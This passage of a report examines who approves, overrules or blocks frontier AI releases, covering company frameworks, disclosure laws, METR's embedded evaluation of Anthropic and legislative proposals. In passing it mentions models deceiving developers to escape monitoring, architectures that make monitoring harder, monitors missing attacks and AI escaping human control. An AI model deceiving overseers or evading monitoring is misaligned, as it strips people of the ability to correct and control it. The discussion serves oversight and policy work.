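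The person responsible for building Gemini therefore also heads the unit whose forum approves it. Pichai could presumably overrule them both, and Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes, so they ultimately decide who sits on the board.

A large company has more people who could object to a launch, including lawyers and security staff with other products to protect. Google can also afford to delay a launch because it earns most of its money from advertising. But a delay may still look bad to investors, and a unit within the company can't refuse an order from its parent.

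Authority is simpler at Meta and xAI, because one person controls each company. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he controls about 60% of the votes, so he could vote out directors who opposed him over a release. Elon Musk controls xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported that it had given up that status by May 2024.

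As with Amodei at Anthropic, other shareholders can't dismiss either founder for releasing a model too late or too soon. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, a director or trustee who thinks the chief executive is wrong has at least some formal way to act on that view, though this has rarely happened.

### What independent comparisons found

In December 2025, METR compared the companies' frameworks, looking for nine elements in each. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all nine. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to capability elicitation and a timetable for testing.

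METR's comparison recorded whether each element was present, but not how strong it was. It gave xAI the same credit for accountability as OpenAI, although only OpenAI's framework identified who makes the final decision. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that it covered.

Two other assessments, which TIME reported in July 2025, did grade quality:

| Company | SaferAI: risk management | Future of Life Institute: overall safety |
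|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− |
| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded companies on how well they manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, graded them on a wider range of practices. They agreed on the top two companies but disagreed on whether Meta or Google came next. A gap of two percentage points is too small to mean much. All of these grades predate the incidents and rule changes of 2026.

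The GovAI team member's 2026 review covers only Google's framework but compares parts of it with other frameworks. The reviewer praises the tracked levels for dealing with risks before they become severe, and welcomes stronger protection of model weights against insiders. The reviewer finds outside accountability weaker at Google than at Anthropic, because Google says only that it may involve outsiders where needed.

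The table below compares all five companies. The entries for Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks. "None known" means that no case is public, but companies rarely publish their internal disagreements.

| Company | Who advises | Who approves | Who can overrule | Is an overruling publicly known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designee | Safety and Security Committee; the nonprofit's board | The committee has requested two delays, but no case is known in which management resisted |
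| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy, and presumably still | The board; the Trust only indirectly, by replacing directors | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers | Launch Review forum; the framework names no one | Not stated; presumably Pichai and Alphabet's board | None known |
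| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated; in practice Zuckerberg | None known |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | No one named | Not stated; in practice Musk | None known |

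## What outsiders can see or stop

The people known to approve or overrule releases all work for the company or belong to a body attached to it. Outsiders have much less power, and most can only learn about a decision, often after the company has made it. Some can examine a model beforehand and give advice. A few public authorities can legally keep a model off the market or force a company to withdraw it.

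### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

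A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack under this law.

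SB 53 doesn't give California the power to delay a launch. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company ignored its own framework when it released its last model, which might make the company more careful with the next one.

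### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders got their best view yet of a frontier company's internal progress because Anthropic invited them in. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. It compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

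speed-up = rate of improvement since October 2025 / earlier rate of improvement.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by one point a month, it would now gain about 23 points a year instead of 12.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

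Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Results from the unreleased models make that hard to believe. Outsiders who study only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

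METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold some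 details from the public, but Anthropic decided which details to withhold, and it had the most to lose.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's scaling policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She can say so publicly but can't make Anthropic agree or act on it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment.

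### Evaluators inside the companies

The review was separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September, who are now in place at Anthropic. On 15 October, the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

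Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Can it publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Investigate a narrow question | No |
| Second | See more of the company's information | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Third | Work with access close to an employee's | Yes, apart from redactions |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

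Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The limit on architecture matters because a design like Astra's recurrent depth can make a model harder to monitor. METR could still test how well monitors work on the finished model, but it would have trouble checking whether Anthropic had properly reviewed a risky design before training.

OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but no embedded evaluator is publicly known to have started there. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

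Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

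Anthropic's October terms now let METR publish criticism without permission, but they don't solve the problem of the review team's small size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, since large banks have whole teams of them. Bank supervisors also have legal authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic over a release, and management might well give way if that happened shortly before a launch, but the terms don't require Anthropic to do so.

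### Testers who can advise

The UK's AI Security Institute can influence a company before a launch, although it has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. An incident during one of its tests contributed to Anthropic's decision to pause training, and Anthropic might not have known about the problem so soon without the test.

The White House also reviews frontier models from companies that volunteer them. Greg Brockman said the review required no change to GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. The reviewers may have found the safeguards adequate, had too little time or expertise to find a fault, or seen no point in demanding a change they couldn't enforce. Without their findings, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

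### Who can legally block a model

The European Commission has had power to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, itself or through independent experts. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue pace, which makes the EU fine a far more serious threat than California's.

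As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not used these powers to block or withdraw a frontier model. It doesn't approve models in advance, so it would normally act after a launch. Its orders apply only to the EU market, so a company could obey one by withdrawing the model there and still selling it elsewhere. The Act largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The US government appears to have kept AI models from the public without a law written for the purpose. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to withhold Mythos and Fable for a time because of their hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). In June 2026, while users were pleading for the return of Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic executive Mike Krieger said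 he wasn't sure why the government had singled it out or what would happen to it, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

If Lieu is right, this is the clearest known case of outsiders stopping a frontier release. It would also weaken Anthropic's claim to have shown restraint, because part of the wait for Mythos may not have been voluntary. Lieu called the use of an export law awkward. His own bill would require companies to report incidents to the government and to have response procedures ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

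### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a launch, that a company's monitors miss many of the attacks it promised to catch. The auditor could report this to the committee, which could ask management to wait. The committee could insist on a delay only if the company had given it that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so the accord adds little there beyond the auditor. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace directors who defy him.

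The accord could still matter at companies that had no such committee, because directors who receive a written warning can't later claim ignorance. It would matter more if auditors could publish their warnings.

### Proposals to move the decision outside

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI development if necessary, a more modest request than an immediate pause. Inc. Russia reported 1,178 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves had also backed the letter.

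Amodei's proposals have shifted in focus from release towards training. In June, he wanted the US government to have legal authority to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory safety tests, much as regulators do with aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed five principles for legislation that would also cover what happens inside the company.

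WPXI and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describe most of them, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that an agency could extend the waiting period:

| Principle | What a law would require | Power it gives outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release | Seeing |
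| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test models | Blocking deployment |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders have access close to an employee's | Seeing |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Blocking one internal use, with possible extensions |
| Pacing | Safety and security must improve as models reach set levels of capability | Blocking training or deployment |

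The last principle would do the most to change who decides. At present, no outsider is known to have clear legal authority to stop a training run that a company's leaders think is safe enough. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the run even if the company never intended to release the model.

The speed limit is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself. If the law also exempted safety work, an agency would have to decide what qualifies. Officials would have less incentive than the company to classify a profitable project as safety work, but they would need enough technical staff to recognise such a project.

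Amodei's plan is still an outline, and lawmakers would have to decide how much improvement in safety is enough. Some people think the plan is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told his followers that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do that. Casar's approach avoids judging each model's safeguards, but someone would still have to decide when a model was too powerful to control.

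Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

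Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But he and Brockman present their principles as a basis for shared industry standards, so their plan gives outsiders a less definite role than Amodei's does. Altman calls the plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He had been more specific about institutions in June, when he and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

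OpenAI also complained in the essay that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Evaluators with similar access to every lab could help even without the power to block anything, because a company might be more willing to delay a model if it knew its rivals were following the same rules.

### Objections to outside control

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which companies turn laws meant to control them to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, said that regulating labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Altman has admitted that some people may be using real risks, consciously or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

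One reply is that a law can apply to only the largest developers, as the main duties of SB 53 do, and exempt small companies until they build frontier models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for less liability and fewer state laws.

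That reply is less convincing because Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a draft bill from the company, leaked before the essay, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. One critic he cites thought the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. The essay may reflect a change of position, but the bills Anthropic supports in Congress will be better evidence of whether its position has changed.

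Le Pogam also objects to giving officials arbitrary power. In his view, Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. An administration might block a company because it had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous model from a friendly company.

If Lieu is right about Mythos and Fable, officials already have some of this power. A dedicated law could require published tests, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Licensed testing bodies would also help, because the officials who can block a model wouldn't have to produce the evidence against it themselves. A high bar for blocking a model protects companies from vindictive officials, but it also makes it harder for conscientious ones to act on worrying but incomplete evidence.

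The remaining objection is that strict American rules would help foreign rivals. Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter regulation. Amodei says American models usually lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months at most, so a 60- to 90-day wait equals about a sixth to a half of that lead. As with the 14-day rule, companies could keep using older models during the wait, but it would apply again to each new frontier model.

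Amodei proposes slowing China's progress as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A law would also bind all American companies. But chip controls take time to work, and they can't stop a foreign government from stealing the weights of a finished American model. Slowing down in the US is therefore much safer if the labs first make their models very hard to steal.
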